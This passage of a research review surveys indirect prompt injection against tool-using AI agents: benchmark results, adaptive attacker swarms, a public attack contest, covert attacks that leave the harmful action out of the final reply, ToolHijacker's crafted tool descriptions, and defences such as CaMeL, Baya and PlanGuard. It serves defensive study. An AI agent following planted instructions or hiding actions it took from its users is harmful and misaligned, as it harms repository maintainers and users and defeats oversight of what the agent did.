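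The researchers next tested whether Userness predicts hijacking, using only gpt-oss-20b. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed upload command. Some stated that the text came from the user, some imitated other models' chat formats, and some gave no hint of a role. Across 1,000 attempts with randomly chosen templates and web pages, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

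Templates that claim to come from the user might be better attacks for other reasons, so the researchers also fitted a regression that controlled for the role each template declared. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. Among templates that declared the same role, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness went with about 1.8 times the odds of success (*e*^0.601).

The tags are detectable in a model's internal activations. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes that identified source markers in four open-weight models with 97.5–100% accuracy. Accuracy was almost as high at the first layer and fell to chance when Leong removed the markers, so the probes were probably detecting the formatting. Leong warns that finding information inside a model doesn't show that its tool calls depend on it, and this warning also applies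 to Userness.

### Cause or correlate

The rise from 2% to 70% shows that a measurement and an outcome are correlated. Mogford, a security tester who repeated parts of the study on gpt-oss-20b, compares the probe to a thermometer, which can identify sick people without causing their illness.

Mogford tried to settle the question by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A direction built specifically to change compliance also did almost nothing, so the method was too weak to count as evidence for or against the role account. Mogford then replaced the hidden states of forged reasoning with those of the reworded version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size had a similar effect.

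Two of Mogford's other results count somewhat against the role account. About 95% of the internal difference between styled and reworded text lay outside the directions the role probes use, and the probe no longer predicted success when the texts compared had the same style. The replication used only 16 harmful requests, so neither result is strong.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of role perception and that the paper's causal claim doesn't depend on that direction. The argument resembles the instrumental-variable method in economics. The researchers kept the command fixed while varying the templates, and they measured Userness before the model produced any output, so the attack's success can't have caused the Userness reading. A hidden third factor would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the source and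 influence compliance. The author thinks anything that did all this would be role perception or part of it.

This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the templates work only by causing role confusion. A template that imitates a chat format might also work by making the command stand out from the rest of the web page. The experiments establish that wording and framing change what models do, and role confusion is a plausible but unproved explanation.

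Another limitation is that the researchers could probe only open-weight models, because probing requires access to hidden states. The four they chose have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. For closed models such as GPT-5, they could observe only behaviour. They expect further training to teach models to spot forged reasoning, so attack success rates on newer models could be very different even if the underlying weakness remains.

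### Attacks that a model registers and follows anyway

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found a strong sign inside models that an attack is present. There should be little sign of one if models simply couldn't tell injected text from a user's request. They trained probes on eight open-weight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best probe for each model scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from its training data. On the two models tested with attacks refined by automated search until they worked, the score was at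 least 0.99.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites another result from Dong and colleagues, on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns that contained an injection the probe had flagged, the model acknowledged the risk in its written reasoning but still failed to act defensively.

Gupta and Tembey's own experiment measured the two kinds of signal separately, comparing 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless texts on each of two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. PIShield, which is trained to detect injected text, distinguished failed attacks from harmless text better than it did successful ones (AUROC 0.90 against 0.64 on Qwen). An adapted role probe showed the opposite pattern (0.63 for failed attacks and 0.82 for successful ones on Qwen), though the gap was much smaller on Gemma (0.76 and 0.80).

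These results suggest that a blatant attack is easy to recognise and reject, while a subtler one may influence the reply with little recognition. That fits the distinction Ye and colleagues draw, but it supports their theory only loosely, because the adapted probe measured resemblance to system text and the experiment was correlational.

Kariyappa and Suh read the written reasoning of models that had broken a higher-ranked instruction, and found another way for a model to go wrong. Sometimes the model missed the instruction in its reasoning or ranked it wrongly. In other cases it reached the right decision in its reasoning but broke the rule in its reply. In one example, the model noted that a secret access code must not appear, then included the code in a pseudocode version of the system prompt. This was the main kind of error Claude Sonnet 4.6 made on safety tasks. The conflicts were between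 system and user messages, but the findings are some of the few such observations on a closed model.

### When instructions in different roles conflict

Ye and colleagues mostly varied how text sounds, whereas *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) kept the wording fixed and varied how it reached the model. The researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios, such as choosing which tool to call first. Each scenario contained up to five incompatible instructions, from the operator, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved note. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, most of which they ran both with and without written reasoning. Their percentages count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

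The position of conflicting lines affected which one the models followed. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first 72–95% of the time, compared with 23–63% when the lines were in separate messages. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy only 6–17% of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 12–42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank roles, followed it 63% and 76% of the time.

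In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the system role than when the same text, with the same label, came first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It may simply reflect the order of the text. These chat formats put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy also changed its position relative to them.

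These results support the claim that a role tag doesn't determine which instruction a model follows. They also show that style can't be the whole explanation, because which instruction was followed changed even when the wording stayed the same. The instructions were short and harmless, and none was a disguised attack. Still, the layout resembles the four-tool reviewer's context, where the ban comes first and the stranger's comment comes in a later message.

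In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, prompts containing two instructions and varied how the prompt marked one as more important. Some prompts used the system and user roles. Others put both instructions in the user message and added a social cue, such as attributing one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Zeng then estimated how much each instruction raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token.

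System and user instructions pushed that score in opposite directions in 26% of prompts, and the system instruction prevailed in only 11% of those cases. When the cue was majority opinion, the instructions pushed in opposite directions in 16% of prompts, and the majority's instruction prevailed in 72% of those cases. A plain-text claim about who wants something therefore had more influence than a formal role, much as Ye and colleagues would predict. But conflicts between roles showed up more often, and the model still sided with the user, which looks more like a failure to rank the roles than a failure to detect them.

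Zeng's attempt to steer the model towards the system role only made it follow instructions more strictly in general. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, added a different vector to the same model and raised the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system instruction from 13% to 53%, over four conflicts about format and style. This is causal evidence that an internal state influences which role the model obeys, though only for one model and four minor conflicts. Without steering, the eight models they tested followed the system instruction between 10% and 96% of the time, so results from one model don't reliably predict another's behavior.

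### A written ban and the choice of tool

A model chooses a tool in the same way it chooses any other word. It computes a score *z* for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*a*) = *e*^*z*ₐ / Σ_b *e*^*z*_b.

The maintainers' ban lowers the scores of tokens that lead to a merge call, and the stranger's comment may raise them. Since *e*^*z* is always positive, text in the prompt can make the merge call very unlikely but can't bring its probability to zero.

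*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how labelling a statement as trusted or untrusted changes its influence on an agent's next tool call. The study used 450 tasks in which the correct call was known, and added a statement that favoured a different tool or argument. Only the statement's label changed between conditions. The statement lowered the log-odds of the correct choice by 2.079 when labelled trusted and by 1.098 when labelled untrusted. If the choice came down to one token, the odds of the correct choice would fall to about an eighth of their original value with the trusted label and about a third with the untrusted label. The untrusted label reduced the statement's influence, but that influence remained considerable.

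They also tested a written policy stating which sources the model could rely on. When the prompt contained untrusted competing text, the policy reduced wrong choices from 14.9% to 9.5%. It helped a Mistral model by 18 percentage points but had no measurable benefit for a DeepSeek model. Explicit bans can work better. When Leong's system prompt prohibited deletion, 15 models called the deletion tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials.

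A small probability can matter on a public repository, where an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ban leaves the odds of a merge at 1 to 10,000 for an ordinary diff and that the stranger's comment multiplies them by 1,000. The chance of a merge is now about 9%. If the attempts are independent, ten such pull requests give a 61% chance of at least one merge. If the model always chose its most likely token, these small chances would disappear, but a comment that made merging the most likely choice would succeed every time.

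## Experiments with simulated agents: how often injected text changes the tool call

Planted text raises the odds of a forbidden call by an amount that depends on the model, the wording and the task, so researchers have to measure it. Most give an agent an ordinary task and simulated tools, plant an instruction in one tool's output, and check whether the agent makes the call the attacker wanted. For the four-tool reviewer, the task would be the review, the planted text would be the stranger's comment in the diff, and researchers would check for a call to `merge_pull_request`.

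The checks vary in strictness. Rashidi counts an attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in the arguments of a call that takes an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also required the agent to finish the user's task. Other researchers count only attacks that the agent's final reply doesn't reveal. Attack success rates for the same model can therefore be quite different across studies.

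### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

The early test sets used fixed attacks, which researchers wrote in advance and ran unchanged against every model. InjecAgent (2024) has 1,054 cases. According to Rashidi, GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of them when it ran as a ReAct agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that InjecAgent tests only single, simulated tool calls, so it doesn't cover longer tasks.

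AgentDojo, also from 2024, is the set of simulated assistant jobs whose tasks Costa and colleagues classified. It pairs each user task with tasks an attacker might want done, making 949 pairs in a recent version. Code in the simulator checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. Researchers also use AgentDojo to test defences.

Researchers can now learn little about the best models from either set. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models by autumn 2025. Even an attack that adapts to the model may achieve little on AgentDojo. They ran one from the public toolkit Prompt Siren against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. Their own attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 tries.

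Older and smaller models still often follow injected instructions. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, ran AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack, which presents the instruction as an urgent message from the user. It succeeded 41.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini. An instruction without that framing succeeded less than 4% of the time on all four models they tested.

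### Attackers that adapt

As Ye and colleagues warned, a model may pass a fixed test only because it recognises familiar attacks. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a test that gives a model less to recognise. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a harmless call unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker plants text to make the agent record health readings. A model's ability to detect dangerous actions such as theft or deletion won't help here, because the call is harmless.

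The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 versions of the planted text, for 320 attempts per scenario. After each attempt, the agent received a score and a record of what the target model did, but not the target's private reasoning. The agents shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. An attempt succeeded only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

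| Target model | Scenarios in which an attack worked within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so they are much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. The researchers also turned off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and they tested no Claude or GPT models. The results still show that a model can get a near-perfect score on the older tests and have a serious weakness.

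The table gives results for the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon itself. None of the three Flash models succeeded as an attacker against Argon within 150 attempts. Argon was better at making the unwanted call look like a necessary step in the user's task. This may be easier in code review than in the tutoring example, since merging a change is a natural step after reviewing it.

### How early the agent reads the text

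Rashidi tested whether it matters when the agent encounters the planted instruction. The study used 20 scenarios, such as looking up the week's meetings or summarising a financial report, each with a normal sequence of three tool calls. Rashidi planted the instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call, and ran GPT-4o-mini once per scenario at each position.

| Depth | Followed the instruction | Reached it but didn't follow it | Finished before reaching it | Success rate |
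|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

Much of the decline occurred because the agent finished before reaching the injected instruction, so it does not necessarily show that models resist late instructions better than early ones. When asked about the week's meetings, for example, GPT-4o-mini checked the calendar and answered without making the second call, where it would have seen the instruction. The scenarios' sequences had only three calls, so the agent reached depths four and five only when it made extra ones. We can therefore infer little from the zeros at those depths about tasks that need five calls.

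Rashidi separates the two effects with a formula:

success rate at depth *d* = *P*(reaches the text at *d*) × *P*(follows it, having reached it).

For depths one to three, this gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 and 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10. The second factor also falls, and Rashidi suggests this may be because earlier harmless results keep the agent focused on its task. But the agent reached the text in only seven trials at each of depths two and three, too few to rule out chance.

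Finishing early gives a code reviewer little protection from a stranger's comment in the diff. The reviewer has to read the diff and normally does so first, which puts the comment at depth one. An instruction in another file is more like the deeper cases, because the reviewer may never open that file.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injected instructions at any depth. In 9 of the 20 trials at depth one, it answered without calling a tool, so it can't have seen the text in those trials. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and still didn't comply. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's rate would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% in a task that forced it to use tools, but those 11 trials don't support such a large rise. Nor do the results establish that Haiku is immune, since zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

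Some of the study's 460 trials also varied the instruction's wording and the limit on the agent's turns. At depth one, a plain instruction succeeded 25% of the time, one that claimed authority 60%, and one that gave the agent a new role 75%. With 20 trials per wording, none of the differences from the authority version was statistically significant.

The paper's results for the turn limit are inconsistent. The abstract reports that limits of three, five and seven turns made no real difference, but a summary diagram shows success rates of 10%, 65% and 65% and describes the three-turn limit as blocking attacks. The diagram is probably wrong, because the detailed counts at depth one are 12, 12 and 13 successes out of 20, or 60%, 60% and 65%. The abstract's finding also makes sense because an agent that obeys the first tool result needs only one more call to carry out the attack.

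### Agents with a shell

Most of these simulated agents choose among narrow tools. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave each agent a shell in an isolated container and set it 40 jobs such as debugging, organising files and deploying software. They wrote 56 attacks, with goals such as leaking credentials and rewriting a repository's history, and planted them in places such as file names, file contents and terminal output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, as judged by another language model.

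Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3%, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a preparatory step, carried it out, and then did what the user had asked. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a team that checked only whether the task was done would rarely have noticed a problem.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending cap cut many of its runs short. Its rate was 11.4% under a separate automated check for concrete traces, such as a changed credential. In a comparison with human reviewers, the judging model also tended to miss successful attacks. These figures are therefore better for showing that the problem is widespread than for ranking models.

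The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple harness and reran them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model the same. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop may be chance, because some attacks that worked once would fail on a second run even in the same harness. Even so, a success rate measured in a simulator can't be assumed to hold for a product.

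### A public competition

People can find attacks that a test's designers didn't think of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early large contest that tested 22 models in March and April 2025 and allowed both direct and indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that concentrated on indirect attacks. The security company Gray Swan AI ran this contest with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes.

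In this contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Participants could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

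The 15 coding scenarios included reviews of pull requests, with text planted in code comments, configuration files, pull request descriptions and similar places. One participant planted an instruction to approve the change at once and praise it only in general terms, much like the stranger's comment in the four-tool example. The success rate was 2.51% in coding scenarios, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and 4.82% for agents with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate may be lower because their coding conversations, which they based on real transcripts, resembled the models' safety training. Participants also chose which scenarios to focus on, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who attacked each type of agent.

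The headline rates understate how often agents make forbidden tool calls, because they leave out actions that the agent disclosed. Disclosing an action doesn't undo it, for example when an automated reviewer merges a malicious change. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in its final reply in 23.7% of the cases where it took it. Given its headline rate, this implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

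Some other features of the contest raised the rates, and others lowered them. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, the organisers switched off external filters, and most models ran without written reasoning. On the other hand, many attempts were presumably poor, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

Forged reasoning was the most successful strategy, with a 4.3% success rate, which fits the experiments by Ye and colleagues. But more than a dozen other strategies came within one percentage point of it. Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only small changes. One template, based on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

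Attacks that worked on a strong model also tended to work on weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models in the contest. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

Models have improved since then. By autumn 2026, attacks from the contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Gray Swan has kept running new rounds, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that companies use.

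Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0% of the time in Rashidi's scenarios, 1.3% in the competition and 8.4% with a shell. Because the rate depends so much on the experiment, none of these figures is the model's general rate of obeying planted text.

### Repeated attempts

Even rates as low as the competition's add up over many attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

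1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, and an average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Suppose one reviewer in ten obeys planted text 10% of the time and the other nine never do. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly picked reviewer succeeds is only about 10%.

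The competition shows this unevenness. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. If they had spread their attempts evenly, and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, though an uneven spread of attempts could explain part of the gap.

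In the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon had succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, the figure after 320 attempts would have been about 26%. The result may have been higher because the attacking agents built on what they had already tried. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 90%, which matches what the researchers found.

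A hundred suspicious pull requests from one person would attract attention on a public project, but an attacker can experiment in private. Anyone who knows or can guess which model and harness a project uses can set up a similar reviewer, test many versions of a comment, and submit only the best one. That comment may not work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally succeeded against, at least half worked again, compared with the 0.5% or 1% chance an attacker would expect from a first try.

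### Attacks that the final reply doesn't reveal

Lee and colleagues studied what users can learn about an attack from the agent's final reply. They call a successful attack overt if the reply mentions the attacker's action and covert if it doesn't. Every success is one or the other, so

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

One study examined 2,087 successful attacks on four models in AgentDojo. After making the attacker's call, an agent could either return to the user's task or stop and write its reply. It stopped in 71% of overt cases, where the reply mentioned the attacker's call. In 68% of covert cases, where the reply left the call out, it returned to the user's task before replying. The study's explanation is that a ReAct agent's reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. An agent that doesn't mention the attacker's call may therefore just be answering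 the user's question, not trying to deceive the user.

The researchers then wrote an attack that exploits this pattern. The planted text is presented as a follow-up request from the user. It contains the attacker's instruction and an instruction to resume the original task afterwards.

| Target model | All successes | Covert successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |
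| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |

The researchers tested the effect of the direction to resume the task by adding it to existing attacks, one of which imitates the markers that separate messages in a chat. On Llama-3.3-70B, the addition raised that attack's overall success rate only from 32.1% to 37.5%, but raised its covert success rate from 2.6% to 26.3%. Adding the direction to a plain instruction raised the overall rate on the same model from 3.9% to 16.9%. Telling the agent that it can finish the user's task therefore seems to make it more likely to carry out the attacker's task as well.

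In the four-tool example, the reviewer could call `merge_pull_request`, open another file, and then post a normal review that doesn't mention the merge. A maintainer could still discover the merge by looking at the pull request on GitHub, but stolen data might leave no trace outside the harness's log of tool calls. Maintainers who want to know what an agent did should check that log, since even a complete and accurate review may omit the harmful call.

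Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which replies disclosed the attack, and checked a sample of its decisions against human labels. The models they attacked were fairly old by 2026, but the pattern isn't confined to those models, since GPT-5 often finished the user's work while under attack in the shell experiments.

### Instructions in a tool's description

An attacker can also plant text in a tool's description, which the model reads before any diff or email. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed one such attack, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. The attacker publishes a tool and writes its description so that agents will choose it over legitimate tools that do the same job.

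Some agents have access to thousands of tools, too many to list in one prompt. A separate program, the retriever, converts the user's request *q* and each tool's description *d* into lists of numbers, *f*(*q*) and *f*(*d*). It scores their similarity, Sim(*f*(*q*), *f*(*d*)), and passes the best matches, five in most of these experiments, to the model. The model then picks one, so the attacker's tool has to be both retrieved and chosen.

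ToolHijacker builds the description of the attacker's tool in two parts. In the simpler version of the attack, a language model writes the first part as a general account of what the tool does, worded to match the requests users are likely to make, which gets the tool retrieved. For the second part, another model proposes wordings and tests them on a stand-in agent that the attacker controls. It keeps and revises the most successful ones to find a wording that makes the stand-in choose the tool for every practice request. The attacker doesn't need access to the real agent, its retriever or its other tools.

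Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Description contains | Retriever includes the tool | Model chooses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First part only | 100% | 5% |
| Second part only | 65% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |

The first part gets the tool onto the shortlist but rarely gets it chosen. The second part is persuasive when the model sees it, but the retriever leaves it off the shortlist about a third of the time. Ordinary hand-written injections did badly for the same reason, since a command to ignore other instructions doesn't resemble a request about the weather, for example.

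Over a wider range of tasks, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time when it was listed among 199 honest tools and 85.1% of the time when it was listed among 9,650. These high rates come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models might choose the malicious tool less often.

ToolHijacker's attacker has to get a tool into the agent's library, while a stranger who opens a pull request can put the injected text in a code comment that the agent will read. The stranger wants the reviewing agent to use the maintainers' own merge tool for the wrong purpose. In ToolHijacker, the agent calls the attacker's tool for the purpose the user intended, and the harm comes from what that tool does with the request.

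The defences also differ. A fixed pipeline stops a malicious tool description from influencing the plan, but plan-then-execute doesn't, because the model reads the descriptions while planning. In other designs, the operator has to control which tools enter the library and check their descriptions. Checking once at installation may not be enough because, as Shi and colleagues note, a tool connected through MCP can change its description after approval.

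## Tests of defences that fix the plan or check each call

If a harness takes its tool calls from a plan written before the agent reads any untrusted text, instructions planted in that text shouldn't be able to add a call, even if the model would follow them. Researchers have built agents that work this way and tested them with attacks. Others have kept the ReAct loop and added a check on each call before the harness runs it. This lets the agent choose its next call based on what it has read, but usually gives a weaker guarantee.

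### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines the two-model design with rules about data. Suppose a maintainer asks it to review pull request 12. The privileged model writes a short program that calls `read_diff`, gives the diff to the quarantined model, and passes the resulting review to `post_comment`. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

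The interpreter also labels each value with its origin. It labels the diff as untrusted, and the review inherits that label because the quarantined model produced it from the diff. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy. For example, the maintainers could allow public comments based on the diff but forbid any comment based on a private configuration file. If somebody has written the right policy, it can prevent the file's contents from leaking, which a fixed sequence of tool names can't do. The labels record where text came from, not whether it is true, so a stranger could still sway the review with a false claim.

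He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, tested CaMeL and several other defences on AgentDojo. They ran four fixed attacks on 882 pairs of user task and attacker task. They left out attacks that need no tool call and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. These are their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Average attack success rate | Time per task under attack |
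|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 seconds |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165 seconds |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 3.4% | 103 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32 seconds |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL with either Gemini or Llama-3.3-70B, as expected from the formal argument. But CaMeL's task completion rate was lower than the undefended agent's, by about 20 percentage points with Gemini and about 23 with Llama. It also took 14 times as long with Gemini and 7 times as long with Llama. He et al. attribute the lower completion rates to CaMeL having to plan without seeing any data.

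The size of that loss is uncertain. These researchers were promoting a rival defence, and both models are old by late 2026. A design that relies on a model to write a correct program should work better with models that are better at programming. The undefended Gemini agent also did badly because it often stopped to ask the user what time it was, which is unrelated to security.

IPIGuard works out in advance which tools depend on which others, but lets the agent make unplanned calls to any read-only tool while it works. This exception may help explain both its higher completion rate and the few attacks that succeeded.

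By writing plans with branches in advance, other researchers have since extended the approach to agents that operate a computer's screen. Untrusted Content Masking, a system for web browsing, keeps the loop but hides the untrusted parts of each page from the main model. The most direct successor for websites is Baya, published in November 2026.

### Baya, a compile-then-execute agent for websites

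AgentDojo's tools are few and clearly documented, but most websites offer nothing comparable. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, which was built to test whether an agent could still plan everything in advance on such sites. Baya implements the design that Piet and colleagues proposed, and the two teams share several members.

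Before Baya handles any task, its developers write an interface for each website by hand. For every operation, the interface specifies the inputs, outputs, conditions for use, effects and possible errors. Some actions, such as voting in the test forum, have no programming interface, so the developers write browser scripts for them and describe the scripts in the same format.

Given a task, a coding agent searches this interface for the operations it needs, writes a Python program and tests it against invented website responses. The agent works in a sandbox with no network access or login details. A separate process holds the login details and runs the finished program on the live site. The program may ask a model to interpret text, but that model has no tools and can only return a value. Few tasks needed such a model, and in 616 of 627 runs no model read any website content.

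Programs written this way often fail at first because websites have undocumented rules. An online shop's interface might list a quantity as optional and then reject any request without one. Baya can rewrite the program up to three times, but the coding agent receives only the old program and an error message from the trusted interface. The guarantee therefore depends on error messages never containing text that a stranger wrote. Chow and colleagues require this of the interface but don't test what happens if the requirement isn't met.

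The evaluation compared Baya with two ReAct agents, one limited to a browser and one that could also use Baya's hand-written interface. The completion rates come from 581 ordinary tasks, and the attack figures come from 84 combinations of a task and a planted instruction on a code-hosting site and a forum.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent's actions | Cost per task | Time per task |
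|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| ReAct with browser and interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| ReAct with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

The attack figures count runs in which the agent took any step towards the attacker's goal, even if it never got there. Attacks achieved their goal only on the forum, against DeepSeek-V4-Flash running as a ReAct agent with the interface, where 5.6% succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ReAct agent with the interface didn't take even a first step towards the attacker's goal in any test. So the experiment supports the claim that planning in advance removes the attacker's influence over which operations run, but it doesn't show that Baya prevented many completed attacks.

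Baya's higher completion rates are more surprising, since restricting an agent might be expected to lower them. The second ReAct agent had the same interface and guidance as Baya, so the interface alone can't explain the difference. Chow and colleagues suggest that writing one whole program suits current models better than choosing actions one at a time. Part of the gain may also come from the harness, because Baya's models wrote their programs inside full coding products such as Claude Code and Codex, while the ReAct agents called the models directly.

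The advantage also varied widely. Baya led the better ReAct agent by 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop's administration site, the ReAct agent with the interface beat Baya with two of the three models. Some jobs are easier in a browser. Reordering an item takes one click on a web page, but through the interface it takes a series of calls to find the old order, fill a new basket, add the address and submit the order. On GitLab, the code-hosting site, Baya completed 92.9% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 77.3% for the same ReAct agent, and the two tied at 72.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

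Baya's results suggest that an agent can plan first without CaMeL's loss of usefulness, but they apply to tasks whose steps someone can work out from the request. Chow and colleagues, like Piet and colleagues, still prefer ReAct for exploratory work, which includes much of code review.

### PlanGuard: comparing each call with a clean plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) keeps the ReAct loop and uses the plan only as a reference. A separate planner model reads the user's instruction and the tool definitions but nothing the agent retrieves. It lists the calls the task should need, with their arguments. The agent then works as usual, except that PlanGuard intercepts each call the agent requests.

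If the call exactly matches one on the list, the harness runs it. If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model, the intent verifier, decides whether the difference is harmless, such as a difference in format between "last_week" in the plan and "lastweek" in the call.

In the four-tool reviewer, the planner would list `read_diff`, `read_file` and `post_comment`. If the stranger's comment persuaded the agent to request a merge, PlanGuard would block the call because the merge tool's name isn't on the list, without judging whether the merge seemed reasonable. This restricts which tools the agent can call nearly as strongly as a fixed pipeline would. The agent can still choose the order of its calls and repeat them, but planted text can't add a tool to the list.

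Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases with DeepSeek-V3.2. To make the test harder, they told the agent in its system prompt that it must execute any command it found in a tool's output. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. Because of the system prompt, 72.8% is not a normal rate for this model, but the setup is a good test of a defence that is supposed to work whatever the model does.

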